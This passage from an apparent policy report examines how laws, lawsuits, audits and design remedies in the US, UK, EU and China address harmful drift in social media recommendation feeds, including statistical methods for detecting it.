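California came close to imposing a general duty with its Age-Appropriate Design Code Act of 2022, which restricted businesses' use of personal data where it could harm children's physical health, mental health or well-being. On 12 March 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that these restrictions were too vague to enforce, according to CNA's *US appeals court voids much of injunction*. Johnson (2026) explains in *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws* that the judges found it unclear whether sleep loss, distraction or hurt feelings would count as harm. They were more favourable to other parts of the law, including a requirement to estimate users' ages.

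Slaughter and May makes a similar complaint about the Digital Services Act. But the European Commission can investigate a company under a broad duty while lawyers dispute what that duty means. In California, by contrast, the American judges blocked the duty before the state could enforce it.

### California's "addictive feeds"

California's Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act of 2024 (SB 976) defines an "addictive feed" by how it chooses posts rather than by whether it causes harm. The term covers any feed that recommends, selects or prioritises users' posts based on information that the viewer provides or that is associated with the viewer or their device. An operator that knows a user is a minor needs verifiable consent from a parent before providing such a feed. Parents must also be able to limit a child's time on it, with a default of one hour a day. Showing posts from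 a creator the user expressly asked to see does not make a feed addictive.

The definition does not mention compulsive use. It classes a feed of chemistry lessons picked from a pupil's viewing history as an addictive feed, but not one that shows every teenager the same shocking videos. An inspector can apply this test by examining which data go into the ranking, without proving harm. For the minors it covers, the law interrupts the feedback loop of the urn model, because the system cannot rank by their past clicks unless a parent agrees. The law does not stop creators from imitating whatever is popular overall.

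NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google, Meta and X, challenged the law before it could take full effect. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (Nelson, 2025), a Ninth Circuit panel refused to block the feed rules. The panel described a spectrum, from feeds that express a platform's own message to feeds that reflect users' "revealed preferences" back to them. Because a feed's place on that spectrum depends on how it is designed, the panel would not let NetChoice argue on behalf of individual companies. Meta, TikTok and Google then brought their own cases.

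On 5 August 2026, federal district judge Davila rejected the three companies' requests to block the rules while their cases continued (*Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, 2026). He held that a feed ranked by predicted reactions conveys no message from the company and is "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". He contrasted it with content moderation. When a platform bans hate speech, people have written a rule that expresses a view about hate speech, whereas the platform can show someone cat videos without anyone at the company having a view about cats.

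The companies had argued that their employees make judgements throughout the process, including the choice to maximise engagement. Davila answered that deciding to show people whatever interests them is different from deciding what to show them.

That distinction is hard to apply to a real ranking formula, because some terms have little to do with the viewer's past behaviour. Twitter's code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts, and Facebook's emergency measures made untrustworthy news less visible. The Facebook measures in particular look like editorial judgements. A platform that wants constitutional protection now has a reason to add more such measures.

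Over time, feeds also do more than reflect the interests people already have. In the seven-week experiment on X, the ranked feed changed whom people followed, which then changed their chronological feeds. This influence does not make ranking a form of speech, since a design can influence people without conveying a message. But California would have much less reason to restrict a feed that only reflected existing interests.

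If other courts accept both this ruling and *Anderson*, platforms could lose both their Section 230 and First Amendment defences. The Philadelphia court held that Section 230 did not protect TikTok because TikTok's recommendations were its own expression, while Davila held that the First Amendment did not protect the companies because their feeds were not their expression. Both outcomes could stand if courts came to treat a ranking as a product feature rather than as anyone's speech. A New Mexico court moved in that direction on 6 August 2026, when it held that Section 230 does not protect a platform's product design, algorithms and engagement features.

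Calvert (2026), in *A California Showdown Over Platforms’ Expressive Rights*, calls the Californian ruling a blow to the platforms' rights and to minors' ability to find lawful content efficiently. Mackey (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues in *California’s “Addictive Feeds” Law Violates Teens’ First Amendment Rights* that teenagers have their own right to receive other people's recommended posts. This argument does not depend on whether a ranking is the platform's speech, because the posts themselves are the speech of the people who wrote them.

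Stanciuc (2026), in *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*, sees the ruling as a template for other states, but it is a preliminary decision by one judge. Later in August, the same judge also refused to suspend the rules during the companies' appeal (MLex, *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law*, 2026). In September, the companies urged the Ninth Circuit to block the rules (MediaPost, *Platforms Push Appeals Court To Block Restrictions On Recommendations*, 2026).

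California had meanwhile passed a stricter law, AB 1709. From 1 January 2027, it bars platforms from giving under-16s addictive feeds, endless scrolling or autoplay, according to Boston 25 News' *Google, Meta and TikTok sue California over law designed to protect children*. A breach could cost up to $50,000 for each affected minor, according to Mint's *Meta, Google and TikTok sue California over new law*, so breaches affecting 100,000 children could cost a platform up to $5 billion.

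Google, Meta and TikTok sued separately on 4 November over a California social media law that they say overrides parents' choices, according to IBTimes UK's *Google, Meta and TikTok Sue To Block California Law*. Atkins (2026) reports in *Calif. Won't Delay Social Media Law Amid Tech Cos.' Suits* that on 3 December the state's lawyers refused to voluntarily delay enforcement and said the companies had waited too long to sue.

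New York's SAFE for Kids Act, passed in 2024, also requires a parent's consent before a platform gives a minor an addictive feed. The law takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general finalizes its rules. She published proposed rules in September 2025.

### Careless design on trial

Thousands of individuals, school districts and governments have sued social media companies, arguing that a maker must design its product with reasonable care. Kaley, a young Californian, brought the first case to reach a jury. She began using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and blamed features including recommendation algorithms and autoplay for her depression, suicidal thoughts and distorted view of her body, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meta & YouTube Found Guilty In Landmark Social Media Addiction Trial* (2026).

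On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had designed their platforms negligently, had known the designs were dangerous and had failed to warn of the risks (Duffy, 2026, *Meta and YouTube found liable in social media addiction trial*). The jury also found that the companies had caused Kaley substantial harm. TikTok and Snap, the owner of Snapchat, had settled before the trial.

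The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta responsible for 70% and YouTube for 30%. Meta's share is $4.2 million, or about 11 minutes of its 2025 revenue of $200.97 billion (Los Angeles Times, *How the landmark verdict against Meta and YouTube could hit their businesses*, 2026). But Duffy counts more than 1,500 similar cases, and if 1,500 of them ended in the same award, the companies would owe $9 billion.

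In June the trial judge rejected Meta's and Google's requests to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Both companies had appealed by mid-July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). Google says the case misunderstands YouTube, which it calls a streaming platform. Meta says nobody can link teenagers' mental health to a single app.

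The reported findings do not separate the recommender's effects from those of features such as autoplay, infinite scrolling and beauty filters, so they do not show that the ranking alone would have harmed Kaley. In addition, a jury decides whether a design injured one person, not whether feeds harm most of their users.

Under this approach, much depends on what a company knew. Kaley's lawyers showed the jury internal documents in which Meta executives discussed attracting and keeping children. According to one, the company had to "bring them in as tweens" to win with teenagers. Such evidence can show that a company's private aims differ from its public ones. But it also gives companies a reason not to study the effects of their products, because a jury may see the results. The EU's requirement that companies assess risks gives them the opposite incentive, at least on paper.

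A second Los Angeles trial was due to test the claims of two more teenagers. Meta settled with both, which left Snap as the only defendant, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026).

State governments have won changes to the products as well as money. In 2023 attorneys general from across the country sued Meta over features that they said drove excessive use by children. Meta appealed under Section 230 to stop the trial, but the Ninth Circuit dismissed the appeal on 10 August 2026, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Celebrates Yet Another Court Order Denying Meta’s Attempt* (2026). Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins* reports that the judges said Section 230 can provide a defence to liability but not immunity from a lawsuit.

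Meta settled on 26 August. Kanefield, Kron and Craghan (2026), in *Meta, TikTok Cases Show How AGs May Redefine Governance*, put the settlement at $17.1 billion, while Meta puts it at about $18 billion. Part of the money depended on YouTube and TikTok adopting specified measures and making matching payments, but neither joined.

The settlement sets a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18 and restricts use at night and notifications during school hours, according to IBTimes UK. Teenagers can choose a non-algorithmic feed, and parents can make it the default. The time limit is on by default, so it will probably affect more teenagers than the optional feed. None of the reported terms changes what Meta's ranking optimises for, so a teenager who keeps the usual feed will see much the same content, but for less time.

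### Who controls TikTok's algorithm?

Congress objected to TikTok's recommender because of its owner. The Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act of 2024 required TikTok's Chinese parent, ByteDance, to sell the app's US operation or lose access to American app stores and hosting services. A sale satisfies the act only if the US operation stops cooperating with ByteDance to operate the recommendation algorithm. The act applies to owners in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, so it does not restrict how an owner like Elon Musk can change Twitter's ranking.

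The US government feared that China could use TikTok to collect Americans' data and secretly alter what they saw. When the Supreme Court upheld the act in *TikTok v. Garland* in January 2025, it relied on the concern about data collection. It therefore did not settle whether Congress may force a change of ownership to change who shapes a feed.

In January 2026 a joint venture took over the US operation. The technology company Oracle and the investment firms Silver Lake and MGX each took 15%, while ByteDance kept 19.9%, just below the act's 20% threshold. The venture said it would retrain, test and update the recommendation algorithm on American users' data, and that Oracle would secure the algorithm in its US cloud. The venture also took charge of content moderation for American users.

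Retraining changes the examples a model learns from, but it need not change which reactions the model predicts or how much each one counts. Suppose a previous owner had doubled the scores of posts on a favoured subject. A model retrained on new data would still feed its predictions into the same formula, and the boost would remain until someone found and removed it. Retraining also does not prevent the new owners from adding their own preferences. Oracle is both an investor in the venture and responsible for safeguarding its algorithm, so its oversight is not independent. As with Musk's purchase of Twitter, outsiders could judge the effect on the feed only by comparing measurements from before and after.

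### Britain's categories of harm

In the United Kingdom, the death of 14-year-old Molly Russell in 2017 strongly influenced the debate about feeds. She had viewed large amounts of material about self-harm and depression before her death. A coroner concluded in 2022 that online content had contributed to her death, and that algorithms had selected some of it without her asking.

The Online Safety Act became law the following year. It requires platforms that children are likely to use to assess the risk of their encountering harmful content, including the part their algorithms play, and to protect them from it. These duties took effect on 25 July 2025, and the communications regulator, Ofcom, enforces them. Its children's codes recommend different treatment for different kinds of content:

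- Platforms should keep pornography and content that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders out of the feeds they recommend to children.
- They should exclude other harmful material, such as violent content, bullying and dangerous stunts, or make it less prominent. Ofcom's guidance also covers content that promotes depression or shames people for their bodies.
- The largest risky services should let children say that they do not want to see certain content.

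The recommendations on ranking apply to services whose recommenders pose a medium or high risk of showing children such content. A platform can instead take other measures that meet the act's duties. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. For adults, the act mainly covers illegal content, because the government dropped a proposed duty on lawful but harmful material in 2022 after objections about free speech.

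The British rules regulate what appears in a child's feed, while California's SB 976 regulates how the operator selects that content. The table shows how each applies to a 14-year-old whose parents have not consented to personalisation.

| Feed | California's SB 976 | Ofcom's children's codes |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry lessons chosen from viewing history | Prohibited | Allowed |
| The same popular videos for everyone, some encouraging self-harm | Outside the definition | The self-harm videos should not appear |
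| Videos encouraging eating disorders, chosen from viewing history | Prohibited | The videos should not appear |

An American state would struggle to copy the British model, because a law that requires platforms to demote lawful posts on certain subjects regulates speech by its content, which American courts rarely allow. The British model is also difficult to apply, because someone has to classify the content correctly. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 candidate videos for a child's feed encourage extreme dieting, and a filter removes 19 of them. If the child has often watched such videos, the ranking model may put the remaining one at the top of the feed, even though the filter caught 95% of them.

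The categories also miss the harm that TikTok calls "Concentrated Content", which comes from repetition. Ofcom's category for content that promotes depression might cover a feed full of despair, but probably not one full of ordinary fitness videos that make a child who has an eating disorder feel worse.

Ofcom's early fines were for simpler breaches than those involving recommender systems. In 2025 it fined the message board 4chan £20,000 for not answering a request for information, and AVS Group, which runs pornographic websites, £1 million for inadequate age checks. An official can test an age check by visiting the site, but a child's feed is harder to test because it depends on that child's viewing history.

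## How can a regulator or researcher detect drift?

To detect drift, an investigator needs to measure a feed at least twice and compare the measurements with a baseline. The choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion.

### Choosing a baseline

Suppose a researcher measures how many of the videos an app recommends to teenagers promote extreme dieting. The share rises from 10% in January to 12% in June, and from 4% to 6% in the app's non-profiled feed. Surveyed teenagers say in January that they would like the share to be 5%, and in June that they would like it to be 9%.

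| Baseline | Level in January | Level in June | Gap between the feed and the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| The feed as it was in January | 10% | 10% | Grows from 0 to 2 points |
| Non-profiled feed | 4% | 6% | Stays at 6 points |
| What users say they want now | 5% | 9% | Shrinks from 5 to 3 points |
| What the same users wanted in January | 5% | 5% | Grows from 5 to 7 points |
| A rule that excludes such videos | 0% | 0% | Grows from 10 to 12 points |

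An earlier version of the feed is the simplest baseline, but somebody has to have recorded it, and it may already have been harmful. Comparing the profiled feed with the non-profiled one helps to separate the effect of the ranking from changes in the supply of content. In the example, people probably posted more dieting videos, and the profiled feed still added six points. But the X experiment found that a ranking can change whom people follow, so a chronological feed may drift along with the ranked one.

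Users' stated wishes are close to what the feed is meant to serve, but the feed can change them too. The fourth row avoids this by holding preferences fixed, one of two "safe shifts" that Carroll and colleagues proposed. The other uses a feed of random items to approximate an ideal that nobody can observe, a person who can access and absorb all content. Few users would tolerate months of random videos, so they train a model on users' past choices to predict how such a feed would change their preferences. In their simulation, the model predicted preferences almost as well as a method that knew the rules governing the simulated users.

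A legal standard does not change with users' tastes, but it has to be specific enough to measure drift against. Ofcom's codes come close to setting a limit of zero for videos in children's feeds that encourage eating disorders. Neither the Digital Services Act nor China's Provisions sets a comparable figure.

### Test accounts

A sock-puppet audit tests a platform with automated accounts, as Baumann and colleagues did in their study of TikTok. Because researchers control the accounts' behaviour, they can run the same script on new accounts in January and June. Any systematic difference in the results then comes from the platform or its content, not from a change in the users.

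Test accounts can also expose false explanations of why a video was recommended. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of accounts that had never posted a comment on TikTok. For 34% of the videos it showed them, TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos". But test accounts don't show how many real people behave like them. Their results are also sensitive to small choices, such as the length of a session, and a platform may detect the accounts and treat them differently.

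These audits also need more accounts than one might expect. Suppose researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise in harmful items from 10% to 12%, and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed. If every recommendation were independent, each group would need

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.12 × 0.88) / 0.02² ≈ 3,800 recommendations

At 200 recommendations per account, that is 19 accounts per group. But recommendations to the same account resemble each other, because the system adapts to the account's history. Suppose the correlation within an account is 0.05, which means accounts running the same script typically get between 3% and 17% harmful items. The researchers then have to multiply the sample size by 1 + (200 − 1) × 0.05, or 10.95. Each group now needs about 42,000 recommendations, or about 210 accounts.

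Watching each account for longer hardly reduces the number of accounts needed. With 400 recommendations per account, each group still needs about 200 accounts, and the minimum is about 190 however long they are watched. Baumann and colleagues' 42 accounts were enough to show how strongly a feed adapts, but under the same assumptions, a comparison of two groups of 21 could reliably detect a rise from 10% only if it reached about 17%.

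Regular monitoring requires even more accounts. If researchers test for a change every month, with a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, they have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, assuming the tests are independent. They can keep the yearly risk at 5% by making each test stricter, but they then need about 370 accounts per group.

### Data from real users

Volunteers can donate their viewing records or install a browser extension that copies their feed, as Milli and colleagues' participants did. Donated data show what real people see and how they respond. Researchers can combine the data with the volunteers' survey answers, which test accounts cannot provide.

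The main weakness of data donation is that volunteers may not represent all users. If 2% of users are vulnerable to dieting videos and they are half as likely as others to take part, a sample of 1,000 donors would include only about ten of them. Browser extensions also don't record what people watch in phone apps. And a donor's feed may change between January and June because the recommender changed or because the donor did, so researchers need test accounts or an experiment to separate the two causes.

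### Code and company records

Published code is most useful for detecting deliberate changes, such as X's cuts to the weight of a reply, if the company's servers run the published version. It is much less useful for detecting changes that result from learning. In the urn model, the same rule produced very different feeds, so an inspector who read only the rule would miss the difference.

A company's own logs can fill this gap, because they record what the system showed each person, and often what it predicted they would do. But they contain no reactions to items that users never saw. If a system has stopped recommending repair guides, its logs don't record how much users would have liked them. Analysts can partly correct for the old system's choices. For example, if it showed an item to one user in 100, they can count each recorded response 100 times. This doesn't work for items the system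 never showed. *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong* (Said, Pera and Ekstrand, 2025) describes this missing data as the core problem of testing recommenders on past data.

Internal documents can show what employees knew and intended, as Facebook's did for "angry" reactions. But the public usually sees them only years later, after a leak or a lawsuit, and sees only the ones the leaker or lawyers chose to disclose.

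### Experiments and long-term holdouts

Outsiders need a dated record of every change to the ranking to interpret an experiment that randomly assigns users to different feeds. This is because a company may alter the control group's feed during the experiment, as Facebook did in 2020.

In a long-term holdout, the company keeps a randomly chosen group of users on an older or different system for months to measure lasting effects. This can reveal drift that accumulates over many small decisions. In the earlier example, no single test could detect the harm from any of the 100 changes, but users who had stayed on the original version would be about 10% more satisfied than the rest. That gap is roughly twenty times the smallest difference the company's surveys could detect.

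A holdout can also be large enough to reveal serious harm to a minority. On a service with 100 million users, a one per cent holdout contains a million people, far more than the 157,000 per group in the earlier calculation.

But like other experiments, a holdout misses the effects of creators adapting to the new ranking. If engineers freeze the old system, it handles new formats and topics badly, and if they retrain it on everyone's clicks, it learns from behaviour that the new system has shaped. Only the company can run such a test, and neither the Digital Services Act nor China's Provisions expressly require one.

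### A formal test of two feeds

*Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media* (Cen and Shah, 2020) proposes an audit that needs neither the system's code nor any real user's data. It applies to rules that require a system to behave similarly for two inputs. For example, a regulator might require an app to recommend similar dieting videos to two teenagers who differ only in whether they have searched for help with an eating disorder.

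The auditor invents pairs of such users, has the platform run its algorithm on both, and compares the resulting feeds. Cen and Shah treat each feed as *m* random draws from an unknown distribution. The auditor estimates the parameters of the two distributions, written θ₁ and θ₂, and the platform fails if

(θ₁ − θ₂)ᵀ *I*(θ₁) (θ₁ − θ₂) ≥ (2/*m*) × χ²(1 − ε)

The left side measures how far apart the estimates are. *I* is the Fisher information, which measures how precisely one can estimate the make-up of a feed of this kind. On the right, ε is the highest acceptable rate of false accusations, and χ² is a threshold determined by ε and the number of parameters, available from a standard statistical table.

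If the only parameter is the share of dieting videos, the left side becomes (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²/[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)], where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two shares. With ε at 5%, the χ² value is 3.84, so the threshold for two feeds of 200 videos each is 0.038. The platform passes with shares of 10% and 15%, which give 0.028, but fails with 10% and 16%, which give 0.040. With 2,000 videos in each feed, it would fail at 10% and 12%.

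Cen and Shah justify the test by how feeds affect users' decisions. They imagine a "most gullible user", who believes exactly what the feed suggests. If even this user would form nearly the same beliefs from either feed, the difference should matter little to anyone else. Their mathematical guarantee holds for very large feeds, and the test is the best possible only when there is a single parameter.

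A platform can also pass the test by making its feeds more varied. Suppose two groups of users each see 50 articles about vaccines, and the average slant of the articles differs by 0.4 on some scale. If the articles in each feed have a standard deviation of 0.5, the test gives 0.64, well above the threshold of 0.15. If the standard deviation is 1.2, the test gives 0.11 and the platform passes, although the averages still differ by 0.4. Cen and Shah welcome this because it rewards platforms for showing people a range of views, sometimes at no cost to revenue, but a regulator who cared about the average slant would see it as a loophole.

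In *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media*, Cen, Mądry and Shah (2023) present a later version that compares the platform's feed with a baseline feed for the same user, such as a random selection of posts from accounts that person follows. They acknowledge that if someone follows conspiracy theorists, the baseline will contain conspiracy theories too. This version seems easier to adapt for detecting drift, because an auditor could use January's algorithm as the baseline for June's, though the company would have to keep January's algorithm in working order.

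Both papers support the method with proofs, but auditors would still have to choose which invented users to test and how to describe the content. The limit on false alarms also assumes that the items are drawn independently. A feed that adapts during a session breaks this assumption, and the platform could then fail the audit because of a chance early click.

*Mathematical Framework for Online Social Media Auditing*, a 2022 paper with a related method, points out that an auditor who needs only a system's outputs can keep testing after the algorithm changes. The company can also keep its code secret. But Cen and colleagues note that an auditor with unlimited queries could reconstruct the algorithm, so the company would want a limit. A tight limit would protect its trade secrets but make small changes harder to detect.

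### Audits under Article 37

Auditors under the Digital Services Act have mostly used methods from accounting. Article 37 requires very large platforms to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. Nineteen providers published the first reports at the end of 2024. The accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the 19 audits, according to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025).

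Auditors gave every company except Wikipedia a negative overall rating because each had missed at least one requirement, according to Tech Policy Press' *5 things to know about the digital services acts first risk assessments*. On average, the companies met more than 85% of the requirements, but neither this figure nor the ratings measure what users saw.

Solarova and colleagues compared how auditors checked whether users could control their recommendations.

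| Platform | Auditor | What the auditor reported |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | EY | Changing the options influenced the recommendations |
| Facebook and Instagram | EY | Users could easily find and change the options |
| TikTok | KPMG | Not enough evidence that the options had worked throughout the period |

EY did not say how much YouTube's options changed the recommendations. For Facebook and Instagram, it reported that the option existed but not how it changed the feed. KPMG was the most candid about the limits of its evidence, and TikTok got a negative conclusion while the others passed. Solarova and colleagues worry that this rewards auditors and companies for vague claims. They read only the public versions of the audits, and the confidential ones may contain more technical detail.

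The auditors also gave no opinion on the central issue, the recommender algorithms themselves. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) found that EY's report on YouTube gave no "opinion, conclusion, nor any form of assurance" on the design, operation or monitoring of its algorithms. KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements. EY did inspect YouTube's code and documentation, but to confirm that the main ranking factors matched the public description.

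EY had also agreed with Meta not to give opinions on what the law means. Campaigners had complained that Facebook and Instagram did not keep users on the non-profiled feed after they chose it. Holznagel notes that EY did not raise this as a problem, perhaps because it had never worked out what a real choice of feed would require.

Auditors have a reasonable excuse for some of this caution, because the Act does not define good risk management in detail and the Commission may later disagree with a standard an auditor invents. The Knight-Georgetown Institute argues that without clear standards, the value of an audit depends on which firm does it. But the law requires auditors to assess compliance, and companies will usually pass if they set the criteria themselves.

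### When the company chooses its auditor

X's experience shows how much the choice of audit firm can matter. FTI Consulting, its first auditor, was the only one to reach negative conclusions on the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. Among other gaps, FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender influenced those risks. X declined to follow FTI's recommendations, arguing that the Commission was still investigating and might reach a different view.

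X hired BDO for the second round of audits, published in November 2025. An industry group advises auditors to withhold their conclusions in many cases where the Commission is investigating the same matter, because the Commission may hold evidence they have not seen. BDO follows this guidance and withheld conclusions on such matters for X. Auditors took the same approach in the first round, when they gave no opinion on the main risk duties of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and AliExpress. Holznagel finds no basis for this approach in the Act, which allows companies to remove confidential details from the public report but not to skip part of the audit.

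Albert asks whether X's change of auditor is a case of audit capture, in which auditors come to serve the companies they are supposed to check. The change alone does not prove capture, since some other EU rules require companies to change auditors regularly to keep them independent. X may also have had more faults to find than its competitors. But any auditor can see that X replaced the most critical firm with one that X could expect to say less. The practice also leaves a gap where scrutiny is most useful, because investigations can last for years.

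Even an independent auditor would struggle with the timetable. The first reports on the four social media platforms covered August 2023 to June 2024, so their newest evidence was about five months old when they were published. KPMG could not get enough evidence to assess all the changes TikTok made to its recommenders in that period. If a feed is harmful in five weeks of a year and each test reliably detects the harm, an auditor who tests one random week has about a 10% chance of catching it. Testing twelve random weeks raises the chance to 75%.

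Later rounds may be better. In the second year, rules on content moderation attracted the most negative opinions, according to KPMG's *2024 DSA audit reports benchmark*. The authorities' formal requests for information instead concentrated on systemic risks and then on recommenders. As the third round of reports was appearing in late 2026, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) described a searchable library that lets readers compare companies' reports from year to year. This makes it easier to notice when a company changes its account of a risk.

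### Access and inspections

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives researchers a way to check the feed itself. Since 29 October 2025, they have been able to apply to a national regulator for data that a very large platform does not publish. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and use the data to study systemic risks in the EU. If the regulator approves, it orders the platform to provide the data.

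The platform then has 15 days to ask to change the request, for example because it would expose trade secrets, and it must suggest other data that would serve the purpose. This is better for researchers than a right to refuse, but they still have to know what to ask for. A team studying drift would want dated records of what the system recommended to the same kinds of user, and of every major change to the ranking. Article 40 gives researchers access to data but does not let them order a new experiment or holdout.

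The Commission has wider powers. It can inspect a company's premises, demand explanations of its algorithms, order access to them and bring in outside experts. In principle, it could run the kind of test that Cen and Shah propose. It has also ordered X to preserve records of changes to its recommender, which is useful because investigators cannot reconstruct an earlier version from the current one.

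Chinese regulators can also inspect algorithms and demand records, but their routine checks rely heavily on the companies. Under rules from 2018, a service that can influence public opinion can either carry out its own security assessment or hire a firm to do it. Events such as a launch, a major technical change or a marked rise in users trigger the assessment, which covers matters such as identity checks, record-keeping and the blocking of illegal content. A feed can slowly narrow without any of these events, so this kind of drift may not trigger an assessment.

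Inspectors examine the feed more closely during campaigns, but companies usually know when they are coming, as they did in the 2024–2025 campaign. Advance notice may get faults fixed quickly, but it makes inspections a poor way to detect drift, because a platform can loosen its limits on repetition again once the officials have left. Inspectors would need the logs from before and after the campaign, or test accounts that the company did not know about.

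## What corrects a recommender system that has drifted?

An operator whose feed has drifted can give users more control, limit repetition and viewing time, or change the ranking's objective. The first two are less drastic because they leave the objective unchanged. Every remedy needs a target, and a new target can be as poor a proxy for the intended values as the old one.

### Buttons and opt-outs

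YouTube has a "Not interested" button for rejecting a recommendation. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) describes a survey of American adults in which 56% knew the button existed. Of those who knew of it and had received unwanted recommendations, 83% had used it. Platform operators estimate that one or two per cent of users ever adjust a control, a much lower figure that may exclude buttons beside a single video.

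Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, tested TikTok's equivalent button, "Not interested". They ran 15 experiments, five each on cooking, fitness and sports betting. In each, an automated account searched for the topic, watched 25 of the results, and then scrolled through 200 recommended videos, watching only those on the topic. The researchers copied the account's feed history onto four new accounts, so they could compare how TikTok responded to different behaviour. For the next 200 videos, two of the new accounts skipped everything. The other two watched videos on the topic and then marked them "Not interested".

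Both methods reduced the amount of unwanted content. The button usually worked better than skipping, even though the accounts had watched each video before rejecting it. This is evidence against the strongest version of the European Commission's criticism, that viewing time outweighs users' explicit choices. But the accounts rejected every video they recognised as on the topic, which few people would do. The button is also hard to find, because users have to open the Share menu or hold a finger on the video. Kaplan and colleagues add that a measurable reduction may still be smaller than users expect.

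In the last stage, one account from each pair started watching the topic again. Within 200 videos, the topic dominated many of these accounts' feeds. This happened more often with cooking and fitness than with betting. A system should adapt when a person's interests change, but TikTok cannot tell from viewing alone whether someone has happily gone back to fitness videos or given in to a habit they were trying to break.

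A block that stays in place until the user lifts it would avoid this guess. In *Better Feeds*, a report for the Knight-Georgetown Institute, Moehring, Cooper and colleagues (2025) want platforms to let users block whole types of item and to honour those choices. They say that existing controls often seem to have little or no effect, and that people use controls more when they can find them easily. But they expect default settings to matter more than anything users have to choose themselves.

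Few people opt out of profiling altogether. Only 0.2% of TikTok's users in the EU choose a feed without it. Moehring and colleagues say these feeds are often hard to find and understand, which may be part of the reason.

A control, such as a button for rejecting posts, lets each user decide what the system should aim for, and outsiders cannot easily manipulate it as long as it affects only that user's feed. If the operator also trains its model on everybody's rejections, an organised group could use the button to bury posts it dislikes.

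### Spacing out similar videos

Dispersion works without any action by the user. Suppose a platform allows at most one dieting video in any five. A person who watches 300 videos a day can still see 60 about dieting, or 20 minutes' worth if each lasts 20 seconds. The rule limits only their share of the feed, but the harm may depend on the total. A daily cap limits the total but allows many dieting videos in a row.

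| Videos watched in a day | Most dieting videos under a one-in-five rule | Most under a daily cap of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 6 | 20 |
| 100 | 20 | 20 |
| 300 | 60 | 20 |

A platform could use both rules, so that the cap protects heavy users and the spacing rule protects everyone else.

The spacing rule's effect also depends on what the feed would otherwise show. If 40% of the heavy user's videos would have been about dieting, the rule cuts the number from 120 to 60. If the share would have been 15%, the user still sees 45, but more evenly spaced.

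Dispersion also leaves the system's model of the user unchanged. The system still predicts that this person will watch dieting videos and keeps learning from the ones it shows, so the feed can narrow again as soon as an engineer relaxes the limit. The operator usually chooses both the limit and the topic labels it depends on.

### Breaks and autoplay

Shorter sessions also reduce the total. Autoplay lengthens sessions by starting the next video before the user decides whether to watch it, which adds to what Kleinberg and colleagues call moreishness.

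The user in the earlier example has a moreishness of 0.8, views 14 items on average and gains 1. If turning autoplay off prevents a quarter of the cases where an item would have hooked the user, moreishness falls to 0.6, the average session shortens to 11.5 items and the gain rises to 3.5. The operator loses 18% of its engagement, all of it from the part of the session that the user would rather have skipped.

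A break could work the same way if it makes people stop and decide whether to keep watching. The model leaves out how annoying a break is to someone who still wants to watch. It also assumes that the break makes people stop, but the celebrity sleep reminders on the Chinese video app raised late-night use.

Default limits should affect many more people than optional reminders, which few users turn on. But neither breaks nor autoplay rules change what the ranking system is optimized for, so an operator can still try to recover the lost viewing time by finding videos that are harder to stop watching.

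### Ranking by what users say they value

The deeper remedies change the ranking score itself. An operator can have it include predictions of how users would answer survey questions. Moehring and colleagues cite research in which combining survey answers with engagement raised users' reported satisfaction. They also regard deliberate behaviour, such as writing a long comment or bookmarking a post, as better evidence of what people want than a quick like or reshare.

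A change that makes people more satisfied over a year can reduce daily use in the first weeks, so a company that runs only short tests would reject it. A long-term holdout could reveal the later gain.

The company still chooses what a survey asks. Facebook has asked users whether a post is good for the world, while YouTube has asked them to rate their experience that day. A prank video might do well on YouTube's question and badly on Facebook's. Creators cannot know which viewers will receive a survey, but they can copy the features of videos that the model predicts people will rate highly.

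A long-term measure can also be a poor proxy. Moehring and colleagues count daily active use among the possible measures of long-term value, but people may keep returning to an app out of habit or because their friends are there. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes how a user's wish for connection becomes an engagement metric for the recommender, then daily active users for the company and quarterly revenue for the market. Under pressure to raise these numbers, a company could adopt long-term value as its official goal and gradually go back to maximising engagement.

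### Ranking for agreement across divides

Bridging-based ranking favours posts that people on both sides of a divide approve of. Suppose a post attacking one party's tax plan wins approval from 90% of the party's opponents and 10% of its supporters, while a guide to claiming a tax refund wins 45% from each. Ranking by average approval puts the attack first, with 50% against the guide's 45%. If the system instead multiplies each post's two approval rates, the guide comes first, with 0.20 against 0.09. Several platforms use a similar method to choose which user-written notes to add to posts as context, but few have used bridging to rank a whole feed.

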